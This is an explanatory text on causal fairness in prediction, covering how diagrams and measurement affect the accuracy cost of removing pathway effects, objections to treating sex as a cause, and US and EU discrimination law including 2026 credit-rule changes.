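Before training a predictor, an analyst decides which variables to record, how to arrange them in a causal diagram and which recorded outcome to predict. These decisions can change the measured loss of accuracy from removing an effect severalfold, and the choice of outcome can turn the loss into a gain.

### More detail on occupation makes the direct effect smaller

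The direct effect depends on which mediators the analyst has measured. For example, adding detail on occupation will usually shrink the direct effect of sex on pay, even though employers' behavior has not changed.

Blau and Kahn (2017), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, give the standard American figures. They used 2010 survey data on full-time workers to estimate how much less women earned than the men's wage equation predicted for them. This unexplained gap depends heavily on which variables the equation includes. The last column applies the formula $a^2/4$ to their estimates, treating the unexplained gap as the direct effect $a$.

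| Variables in the equation | Women's hourly wage relative to men's | Unexplained gap (log wage) | Most that averaging sex out can add to squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0.231 | 0.013 |
| Education, experience, region, race | 82% | 0.197 | 0.010 |
| The same, plus occupation, industry and union coverage | 92% | 0.088 | 0.002 |

Adding the job variables cuts the unexplained share of the gap from 85% to 38%, and the accuracy lost by removing that share falls to a fifth of what it was. Which share better represents the direct effect depends on why women hold worse-paid jobs. The 38% is missing the effect of employers steering women into those jobs, if they do so, while the 85% wrongly counts the difference in jobs against employers if women choose them for other reasons.

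Poor measurement has the same effect as missing detail. Suppose the analyst in the linear model of pay has only a noisy occupation index, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the index's variance within each group that reflects real differences in occupation. A regression gives the index a weight of $g\lambda$ and sex a weight of $a + gb(1-\lambda)$, because sex picks up the part of occupation that the index misses.

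| Quality of the index ($\lambda$) | Direct effect | Cost of removing it | Indirect effect | Cost of dropping the index | Cost of both | Error of the best unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0 (no information) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Halving the quality of the index reduces the ratio between the accuracy costs of the two removals from 17 to less than 4. In every row, removing both effects leaves a model that predicts average pay for everyone, with a squared error of 2.25. The excess loss still ranges from 0.25 to 1.25 because it is measured relative to the best unconstrained model, which is worse when occupation is missing. A firm with poor records will therefore lose little accuracy by removing both effects, because its unconstrained model was already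 inaccurate.

### Is marital status a mediator or a confounder?

The Census analysis treats marital and family status as mediators, while one analysis of the Adult data treats relationship status as a confounder. Data on sex, marriage and pay cannot show which is right, but the choice affects the accuracy cost. In the linear model, neutralising a variable that carries 0.5 of the gap has an accuracy cost of at least 0.50 if it is treated as a mediator and 0.94 if it is treated as a confounder. Under counterfactual fairness, the mediator has the higher cost because a confounder has none.

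Sex may affect when people marry and whether they have children at home, which would make marital and family status mediators. But sex and marriage can also be associated because of who is in the workforce. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are married, and that everyone works except half of the married women. Then 50% of male employees are married, compared with 33% of female employees, even though sex has no influence on marriage. An analyst who treats marriage as a mediator would then report an indirect effect that does not exist.

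Another problem with the Adult data is that relationship status includes the values "husband" and "wife", so for many people it records their sex. This probably explains why an analysis that treated relationship status as a confounder found 97% of the gap to be spurious. A variable that contains the protected attribute cannot be a confounder for it, and the formulas would need data on men whose relationship status is "wife".

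### Hidden confounding, and bounds in place of estimates

When an unrecorded trait such as ambition affects both occupation and pay, a regression overstates the weight on occupation. If it overstates the weight by $\delta$, it also understates the direct effect by $b\delta$, because its estimates must still add up to the whole gap between men and women.

An analyst who estimates a direct effect of 0.5 and a weight of 1 on occupation should therefore allow for

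$$\text{direct} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad \text{indirect} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is between 0 and 0.5, the direct effect is between 0.5 and 0.75 and the indirect effect is between 0.25 and 0.5. These ranges show uncertainty that two point estimates would omit, but they depend on a judgement about $\delta$. To inform that judgement, the analyst can leave out a trait that the data do contain, such as education, and measure how far the weight on occupation moves. The analyst can then assume that ambition matters no more than education does.

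Hidden confounding of this kind does not prevent an analyst from enforcing a ban. The analyst knows the prediction formula and can observe how occupation differs by sex, so the effects on the *prediction* are known exactly. What becomes uncertain is the target that the matching rule sets for a permitted effect. Removing the direct effect while matching the indirect effect costs at least

$$\frac{(0.5+0.5\,\delta)^2}{4} + \frac{(0.5\,\delta)^2}{2V},$$

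where $V = 0.284$ as before. This rises from 0.06 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.25 at $\delta = 0.5$. The cheap removal becomes four times as expensive, because the analyst now also has to shrink an indirect effect that the raw data overstate.

Hidden traits that affect how the groups differ on the mediator are a worse problem. Family wealth, for example, goes with race and influences occupation. If it isn't recorded, the analyst cannot tell how much of the difference in occupation is due to race, and so cannot verify even a ban on the indirect effect. In *Fair Enough?*, a review from the standpoint of people who build such systems at a bank, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) recommend causal tools but warn that they need strong and often unverifiable assumptions, and that wrong assumptions can lead to harmful decisions.

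### Can sex be separated from its mediators?

All of this assumes that a correct diagram exists. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that there isn't one for sex and race. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Direct and indirect effects depend on this assumption because the mixed counterfactual $Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}$ changes a person's sex in the pay equation but not in the occupation equation.

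They use religion as an analogy. Believing in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, a relation they call constitutive, rather than a cause or effect of being Catholic. A modular diagram implies that if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects, which is absurd.

Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, so what we know about water no longer applies. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex and choice of department at Berkeley are related in a similar way. People associate mathematics with men, and that association is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, "sex" would no longer be the same variable. Pearl usually answers doubts about modularity by saying that a model can describe an intervention that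 nobody can carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the obstacle isn't a practical one, because the intervention would change what the variable is.

They also ask why a direct effect of sex would be discrimination at all. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but a different sort of wrong from rejecting women, because sex affects how people fare elsewhere in society and earlobes don't. The diagram treats those other effects of sex as indirect effects. On this view, asking how admissions would treat women in a world without those effects tells us little about discrimination in ours.

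Causal modellers have several replies. Marcellesi (2013, *Is race a cause?*) had already rejected the argument that race cannot be a cause because nobody can manipulate it, and added that racial discrimination cannot be explained unless race is a cause. This reply answers the older objection about manipulation better than it answers the one about meaning.

Greiner and Rubin also reply that the cause is the decision-maker's *perception* of race, which an experimenter can change. Weinberger (2023) objects in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that this fits only the direct pathway, because an employer's perception of an applicant today cannot explain the qualifications she already has. Regoli and colleagues add that modelling what people perceive requires understanding what the category means to them, which was the original difficulty. The dispute has legal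 consequences because some Supreme Court justices define one form of discrimination as an outcome that race caused, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What is perceived when race is perceived*.

Weinberger's own proposal starts from an experiment in which researchers sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names and counted the callbacks. The names matter only as signals of race, so the experiment can detect racial discrimination without anyone changing a person's race in isolation, even if race is a social construct. Weinberger restricts the argument to cases where someone detects a person's race. It supports the idea of a direct effect but gives much less support for the effects through education and occupation, which account for most of the measured cost.

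Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that race is made up of other features. They treat it as a higher-level description of those features, roughly as temperature is of moving molecules. The modeller has to state which features make up race, and critics can dispute the list. This seems the most useful reply for anyone measuring costs, because it shows how the choice of features changes the result. If occupation is part of what makes up sex, its influence on pay belongs to the effect of sex itself. In the linear model, the "direct" effect would then be 1 instead of 0.5, and the accuracy cost of removing it by dropping both variables would be 1.25 instead of 0.06.

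More radically, *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) replaces interventions with backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every causal law intact and consider what earlier conditions would have had to differ for the person's attribute to be different. That avoids modularity, but a person's attribute could have been different in many ways. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) give the example of a Black defendant called Bob. In the counterfactual where Bob is white, he might have been born to white parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each possibility gives him different mediators, and so a different indirect effect to remove.

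Averaging sex out of a salary formula changes its squared error by a definite amount, whatever sex is. But the objection casts doubt on whether that amount measures the accuracy lost by removing one mechanism of discrimination and leaving another in place.

### Accuracy against a biased record

Every accuracy loss so far measures disagreement with recorded outcomes. If an employer underpaid women in the past, a model that predicts equal pay will match the payroll records less accurately, which is hardly a defect. Regoli and colleagues call this label bias, and point to a related problem in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

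The linear model shows how much of the cost biased records can explain. The table gives the squared error of four predictors, all trained on recorded pay, against two standards of fair pay. Under the first, the direct premium of 0.5 for men is pure discrimination, so fair pay is $W$ plus noise. Under the second, sex should not have affected occupation either, so fair pay also leaves out the indirect effect.

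| Predictor | Recorded pay | Pay without the direct effect | Pay without either effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Sex averaged out | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Sex averaged out, occupation adjusted | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Average pay for everyone | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.25 |

The unconstrained model is the most accurate only in the first column. In the last, it does worse than both models that use occupation fairly. (The errors stay above 1 partly because fair pay here means paying men at the women's rate, so models trained on the payroll predict too much on average.)

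Predicting average pay for everyone is by far the worst choice in every column. Discarding occupation loses the pay differences among women and among men, which are real whichever standard applies. Biased records can therefore explain away only the part of a cost that comes from differences between groups, not the part that comes from losing information within each group. In the Census salary data, this lost information made up about 95% of the increase in squared error from removing the indirect effect, so discrimination between men and women in past pay can account for very little of that cost, unless recorded pay also misstates how women compare with other women.

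### When the fair predictor is the most accurate one

Anthis and Veitch give exact conditions under which the loss disappears. They compare the training data with an unbiased population, and assume that the protected attribute has no confounders and that changing it would not change the outcome. Any association between the two in the training data then comes from how the data arose. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor on the training data is also the best of *all* predictors on the unbiased population if either of these holds:

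- **Selection on predictors.** Whether a person is in the data depends on the attribute and the inputs. A bank's records, for instance, cover only people who chose that bank, and their finances and their group both influenced the choice.
- **Selection on the outcome, with the outcome equally common in both populations.** For instance, people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are wealthier people.

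The proof is short. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only $U$, the part of the inputs that the attribute does not influence, so for squared error the best one is the average outcome given $U$ in the training data. In the unbiased population nothing else is informative, so the best predictor there is also the average outcome given $U$. It remains to show that the two averages are equal. Selection on predictors does not alter the chance of the outcome for a given $U$. Selection on the outcome can alter it, but it leaves the distribution of $U$ among people with a given outcome unchanged, and by Bayes' theorem

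$$P(Y \mid U) \propto P(U \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

If the outcome is equally common in both populations, every term on the right is the same. If 10% of the population has the disease but 30% of the tested patients do, the fair predictor will overestimate everyone's risk.

The theorem does not cover mismeasured outcomes, such as arrests used as a proxy for crimes, because the result then depends on how the errors arise. Anthis and Veitch tested that case experimentally. They added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data, let it influence the recorded race of the people who had it, and then corrupted the data in three ways. For the fair predictor, they used full-model averaging, which is counterfactually fair under their assumptions.

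| Bias in the training data | Accuracy on biased data: unconstrained → fair | Accuracy on unbiased data: unconstrained → fair | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured outcome | 82.8% → 77.0% | 80.3% → 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% → 86.1% | 85.7% → 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% → 86.6% | 87.0% → 87.0% | 86.8% |

With mismeasured outcomes, an auditor using the biased data would report that the fairness constraint lowered accuracy by almost six points, when it actually raised accuracy by nearly two. The fair model was still well short of one trained on correct outcomes, so the constraint recovered only part of the accuracy lost to mismeasurement. In the last row, a model trained on the unbiased data does slightly worse than the others, which suggests that differences of 0.2 points are noise.

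The assumption that the attribute does not affect the outcome is severely restrictive because it excludes the case in which constraining mediators reduces accuracy most, where sex influences a qualification that actually improves performance.

### Experiments in a simulated fair world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that accuracy should be judged in a world where the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. They simulated credit applications 25 times, each time producing one dataset in which the attribute affects debt, loan amount and default, and another in which it does not.

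They trained a series of models on the data with these effects, using increasingly strong penalties on the group gap. As the gap narrowed, the models' AUROC fell on test data of the same kind but rose on test data from the fair world. Wick, Panda and Tristan had reported a similar reversal in 2019 without a causal model.

Nobody can collect data from a fair world, so Leininger and colleagues also tried to approximate such data. They used the rank matching of Plečko and Meinshausen and a related method called "warping", which uses regression residuals. They changed the outcomes as well as the inputs, then trained and tested an unconstrained model on each version of the data. They repeated this with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 68% of white and 49% of Black applicants.

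| Data | Simulated credit: gap | AUROC | Mortgages: gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 points | 0.887 | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| Fair world | 1.3 | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| Rank matching | 1.8 | 0.886 | 1.1 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 1.8 | 0.893 | 0.6 | 0.713 |

The small differences in AUROC fit the earlier finding that adjusting mediators keeps the information within groups, but they are weak evidence that the adjusted predictions are correct. In the mortgage rows, each model is tested against outcomes changed by the same adjustment, so a high score shows only that the adjusted outcomes are predictable. The recorded outcome is also the lender's decision, which is not a record of who would have repaid.

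The reversal in the simulation follows almost directly from its design. If the test world is built so that the groups are equal, predictions that treat them more equally will tend to be more accurate. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a correct diagram, no hidden confounding or selection, and a judgement that every effect of the attribute is unjust.

### When the groups really differ

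If the true outcome differs between groups, lost accuracy is a real loss, even if the cause of the difference is unjust. For example, poor access to care can leave a minority with worse chronic illness, which puts those patients at higher risk. A model that predicts the risk they would have had in a fairer world will underestimate their need for treatment.

An effect is often partly bias and partly real. In the linear model, suppose that $u$ of the 0.5 direct effect is bias in the records. If the average level of pay is set correctly, keeping the effect adds $u^2/4$ to the squared error against true outcomes, and removing it adds $(0.5-u)^2/4$. Removal therefore improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the effect is bias. The recorded outcomes alone cannot determine that share, so finding it requires outside evidence, such as a better measure of performance or an audit of how the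 records were made.

### Why equal error rates can be nearly free

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, seem to contradict Plečko and Bareinboim's view that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They studied education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety programmes with limited places. A model ranked people or cases by need, and the programme served those at the top of the list. The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who really had the need. For fairness, they wanted recall, the share of those in need whom the programme reached, to be equal across groups.

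Their method did not change the model. It set a separate cutoff for each group so that recall was equal across groups and the total number of places stayed the same. Disparities fell substantially, with a negligible loss of precision in every setting.

The two conclusions are compatible because the constraints are different. A perfect predictor satisfies equal recall. Suppose a programme has 300 places, and 200 people in one group of 1,000 and 100 in another group of 1,000 need help. A perfect model selects exactly those 300 people. Its recall is 100% in both groups, so requiring equal recall does not reduce accuracy.

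The same model selects 20% of one group and 10% of the other. If the attribute causes the difference in need, a constraint on every pathway forbids these unequal rates. With 150 places for each group, the programme would leave out 50 people in need and admit 50 who are not in need, so precision would fall from 100% to 83%.

Requiring equal recall can make real models less accurate, because their predictions are imperfect. The loss is small, as in the New York pretrial simulation, because moving a cutoff changes decisions only for people close to it. This loss shrinks towards zero as predictions improve, but the loss from removing a pathway does not. If men really do earn 1 unit more than women on average, closing that gap would add at least 0.25 to the squared error of even a model that predicted everyone's pay exactly.

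## Choosing which pathways to constrain

An organisation that knows what each removal costs still has to decide which effects to remove. In each of their three examples, Plečko and Bareinboim plot the group gap against the excess loss for all eight predictors and have an imaginary team pick one. They do not set out a general procedure, but the examples suggest one:

1. Agree on the causal diagram, and note any variable whose role is in dispute, such as marital status.
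2. Decide which mediators and confounders the predictor may use. The people it affects should have a say, along with whoever is legally responsible for the decisions.
3. Train a predictor for each combination of effects, and check that it meets its constraints.
4. Plot the group gap against the excess loss.
5. Discard a predictor if another one has both a smaller gap and a smaller loss.
6. Choose among the rest.
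7. Record the choice, the alternatives and the reasons.

Step 2 should come before step 4, because someone who already knows that removing a mediator will greatly reduce accuracy has a motive to call it legitimate.

For the Census salaries, adding up the measured changes gives the approximate position of every predictor. A negative gap favours women.

| Effects removed | Gap in log pay | Increase in RMSE | Survives step 5 |
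|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.29 | 0 | yes |
| direct | 0.09 | 0 to 0.01 | yes |
| spurious | 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.03 | no |
| direct, spurious | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.04 | no |
| indirect | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.07 | no |
| direct, indirect | −0.06 | 0.06 to 0.08 | yes |
| indirect, spurious | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.10 | no |
| all | 0 | 0.08 to 0.11 | yes |

Removing only the direct effect gives a smaller gap and a smaller loss than any of the four discarded options. But people may care about what contributes to the gap rather than its size. Suppose everyone had agreed in step 2 that differences in age, race and nationality must not contribute to the pay gap. Removing only the direct effect would then be unacceptable, even though it leaves a smaller gap than removing both the direct and spurious effects, which would be acceptable. So step 5 should discard a predictor that satisfies step 2 only in favor of another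 that also satisfies it.

### The three illustrative choices

In the salary example, the team removes only the direct effect, which eliminates most of men's advantage in predicted pay with almost no loss of accuracy. This choice is easy to defend, but the team hardly needed the plot to make it, since US law already forbids employers to pay people differently because of their sex.

The example gives no reason why the remaining effects are acceptable, which is the harder question. An employer could easily justify paying a woman less because of her qualifications, but not because of her marriage, and the mediators include both. The measured loss of accuracy from removing the indirect effect covers all the mediators together, so most of it may come from education and work. Measuring the loss for each mediator separately would show whether the government could stop using family status without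 losing much accuracy.

For COMPAS, the team proposes to remove the direct and spurious effects. On average, this lowers the AUROC by about 0.06 and narrows the gap from about 8 percentage points to 5. Removing the direct and indirect effects instead would lower the AUROC by 0.12 and narrow the gap to 3 points. Neither option is better on both measures, so the choice depends on considerations outside the plot.

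Those reasons seem to favour the opposite choice. The spurious effect comes from age and sex, which race does not cause. The indirect effect comes from defendants' records and current charges, which depend partly on whom the police arrest and what prosecutors charge them with. If the police and prosecutors treat people differently by race, the team removed the effect that is easier to defend and kept the other. An older defendant could also object that the court had stopped counting age in their favour. The team relied on the fairness-utility ratio, which is nearly the same for the two effects.

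The credit team considers removing the indirect effect, which would lower AUROC by 0.05 and reduce the gap by 1.5 points. After talking to a regulatory consultant, it decides to constrain nothing, on the grounds that the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour. That reasonably describes financial history, but the mediators also include education and marital status, which it does not describe. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, so a US lender could not use this justification.

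The unconstrained model also uses sex directly. Removing that effect did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the same Act forbids sex discrimination. The team would have done better to remove the direct effect, drop marital status and consider the other mediators separately. The borrowers had the most at stake but took no part in the discussion.

### Does a high cost make a mediator legitimate?

The credit team kept its mediators because of what they measure, not because of how much accuracy it would lose by removing them. A large loss of accuracy does not by itself justify keeping a mediator, because it shows only that the mediator helps predict the recorded outcome.

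A mediator can improve predictions for bad reasons. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people who live there are more likely to have been arrested before and more likely to be arrested again, even if they offend no more than others. Prior arrests then predict future arrests well, and dropping them appears to reduce accuracy a lot, but part of that reduction comes from losing information about police patrols.

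The loss of accuracy also varies with the removal method and the quality of the records, but whether an employer may pay people according to their occupation cannot depend on either.

The loss of accuracy from removing a mediator is more useful for refuting a claim that the mediator is necessary than for proving one. If an employer can stop using a mediator that widens the gap and still predict just as well, it will struggle to show that it needs the mediator. The exception is a requirement that serves a purpose the recorded outcome doesn't measure. A first-aid certificate may not predict a shop assistant's sales, but the shop may still need someone who has one.

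### How the law treats the pathways

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. A direct effect corresponds roughly to disparate treatment, and an effect through a mediator to disparate impact.

In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs both. A disparate impact case has three stages:

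1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The employee can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Plečko and Bareinboim write that the plaintiff must show that no less discriminatory practice achieves the same utility, but the plaintiff's role is to show that such a practice exists. An employer could use a plot of gap against loss to show how much accuracy it would lose without a mediator, and an employee could use it to identify a predictor that is almost as accurate but has a smaller gap. The statute does not specify how much accuracy an employer must give up.

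Courts do ask what an employment practice predicts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black than white applicants. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that these requirements were related to performing the jobs.

Under EU law, direct discrimination is unlawful apart from limited exceptions, but an organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification. But in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) the court held that an employer cannot justify sex discrimination solely on the ground that avoiding it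 would cost more. A loss of accuracy can help show that a practice is necessary, but the employer still has to show that its aim is legitimate.

The legal and causal categories do not match exactly. Disparate impact and indirect discrimination cover any neutral practice that disadvantages a group, whether or not the attribute caused the underlying difference. A rule based on age can therefore have a disparate impact by race, although its effect is spurious in the causal sense. A lender that chooses zip codes to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even if the effect runs through a mediator.

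The ban on disparate treatment also restricts the methods for removing other effects. Mediator adjustment preserves accuracy by giving men and women in the same occupation different index values. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, and a court might object to other adjustments for the same reason. The most accurate predictor with no average indirect effect has the same problem, because it applies different rules to men and women. If both methods are unlawful, an employer that wants to remove the direct and indirect effects in the linear model has to drop occupation, which loses five times as much accuracy as mediator adjustment.

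### US enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies are moving away from disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing them to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

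Credit followed on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that deleted the "effects test" for disparate impact. Regulation B implements the Act and had included the test since 1977. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that other statutes contain, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, but the CFPB adopted it as proposed, the law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

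The rule has been in force since 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The parties will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

Much of disparate-impact law remains in force because agencies cannot repeal statutes. Title VII has expressly included disparate impact since 1991, and employees can sue without the government's help. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages. In a guide for compliance staff, Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose own laws still recognise it in lending.

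The change weakens lenders' incentive to constrain mediators. Under the effects test, a lender that gave up some accuracy to narrow a gap also lowered its risk of a federal claim. That benefit is gone for ordinary consumer credit unless the court restores the test. Few lenders would voluntarily give up accuracy for a gap reduction as small as the one in the credit example. Constraints that sacrifice little accuracy may still be worthwhile as protection against state claims or a change in federal law.

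Lenders still have an incentive to remove direct effects, because disparate treatment remains unlawful. But they can respond by deleting the attribute and refitting the model, which leaves proxy effects in place. The effects test let regulators challenge the resulting gap without proving intent. The new rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people with poor access to credit. These lenders therefore have fewer ways to offset a gap that arises through mediators.

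Lenders also have less reason to measure the loss of accuracy. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, the rule affects the consulting firms that banks hire to check their compliance with fair-lending law. Two such firms, BLDS and SolasAI, are among the plaintiffs.

### When a fair policy is worse for everyone

The procedure compares predictors, but people are affected by the decisions made with them. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues) argues that causal fairness rules almost always lead to decisions that nobody with reasonable goals would choose.

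Their main example is a college with a limited number of places. Everyone involved wants more graduates, and some people also want more students from a target group, such as an underrepresented race. The value of admitting an applicant with recorded facts $x$ is

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is in the target group}],$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight a person puts on diversity. One admissions policy strongly dominates another if it has a higher total value for every $\lambda$ under consideration.

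Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that for almost every distribution of applicants, some other policy strongly dominates any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are as rare as drawing exactly one half when picking a random number between 0 and 1. For path-specific fairness, the main conditions are:

- People agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how to compare applicants from different groups.
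- Each group can include applicants worth admitting.
- The value of applicants varies continuously. Their value in the real world must also not determine exactly what it would have been had they belonged to the other group.
- The fairness rule applies separately at two or more levels of some recorded characteristic, and both groups occur at those levels.

The proof begins with the fact that an undominated policy must admit the highest-value applicants within each group, so the policy consists of one cutoff per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cutoff determines the other. A fairness requirement at one level therefore fixes both cutoffs, and the requirement at another level then holds only by coincidence.

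In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected preparation for college and test scores. The college saw only race and test scores. Under the fairness rule, race could not influence admission through opportunities and test scores. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the best policy that satisfied this rule was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission.

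A second theorem explains the lottery. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, the rule requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the test scores they might have had as members of the other group. The average can be that high only if every one of those scores gives the same highest chance. So if any applicant could have had any score, everyone must have the same chance. Adding age to the records would let the college select by age, but still not by test score.

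A smaller example shows how much worse a lottery can be than selecting applicants. Suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. The target group has 40 strong applicants and the other group has 60. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 60 of the 100 students graduate. The college could instead admit all 40 strong applicants and 15 weak ones from the target group, plus 45 strong applicants from the other group. It would have 55 students from the target group instead of 50, and 81 graduates instead of 60.

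The lottery result does not hold if belonging to the other group would change everyone's test score by exactly $c$ points. A college can then satisfy the rule with cutoffs that are $c$ points apart. The linear model makes the same kind of assumption, that being a man raises everyone's occupation index by 0.5, which is why mediator adjustment loses so little accuracy there. The first theorem does not cover these constant shifts, because each person's real value determines their counterfactual one. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact shifts to be rare in practice. If they are right, the small loss of accuracy partly reflects an unrealistic assumption.

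Plečko and Bareinboim constrain averages over the whole population, which the theorem as stated does not cover. The theorem's starting point, that any undominated policy has to rank people correctly within each group, still applies. In the linear model, averaging out sex and adjusting occupation both preserve that ranking. Dropping occupation destroys it, and the most accurate predictor without an indirect effect reverses it for some men. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the constraints that reduce accuracy most, because both problems come from discarding information about individuals.

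One reply is that people and courts care about reasons as well as outcomes. The theorem covers only people who judge a policy by who gets in and who graduates. It leaves out anyone who objects to admitting applicants by race and may therefore prefer a policy with fewer graduates and less diversity. The better policies in the college example also set a different cutoff for each race, which US colleges have not been able to do lawfully since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Reasons also matter for accountability, because a rejected applicant can challenge the use of a particular fact more easily than a choice of $\lambda$ that the college never disclosed.

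This argument works well for a ban on direct effects, which leaves most of the useful information in place, but poorly for the lottery, since few people would think that ignoring all qualifications shows respect for reasons. Nilforoshan and colleagues would build the desired outcomes into the objective instead of constraining pathways, though they acknowledge that effects are hard to estimate and preferences hard to elicit.

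Their criticism suggests that step 5 should also compare each remaining predictor with the best lawful policy that lacks the constraint, counting both good outcomes and people selected from the disadvantaged group. If the predictor does worse on both, its supporters should have to justify the loss.

### Letting users choose effects in generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, October 2026) extends the choice of pathways to language models. In one example, an analyst needs invented stories about job applicants to test an employment-support service. She supplies each applicant's sex and age, and the model fills in education, employment and salary. She wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the differences that arise through education.

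The method has five steps:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The software estimates from survey data how those variables occur together in the real population.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user selects the effects to remove and names any exempt mediators. The software then changes the survey data by rank matching.
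5. It draws a record from the changed data and tells the language model to write a story that contains those facts.

A pathway is exempt if it passes through at least one exempt mediator, so exempting education also permits sex → education → employment → salary. If the protected attribute influences a cause of an exempt mediator, the user should exempt that cause too. Otherwise the data alone may not identify the permitted effect, and the method has to assume that people keep their ranks.

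Okanović and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with 4 to 31 billion parameters, on three US surveys and one synthetic population. A language model extracted the facts from the stories, and the researchers used those facts to estimate the effects. The table shows the average size, in percentage points, of the effects on each dataset's final outcome, such as diabetes or a low salary.

| Selected for removal | Quantity measured | Reference population | Generated stories |
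|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | direct effect | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect effect | indirect effect | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious effect | spurious effect | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| All three | group gap | 6.6 | 0.5 |

Across intermediate and final outcomes, the selected effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. In the other seven, it was already tiny. The four models gave similar results, as expected, because the software chooses the facts and the models only write them up. The tests therefore provide no evidence about language models that score applicants or make decisions themselves.

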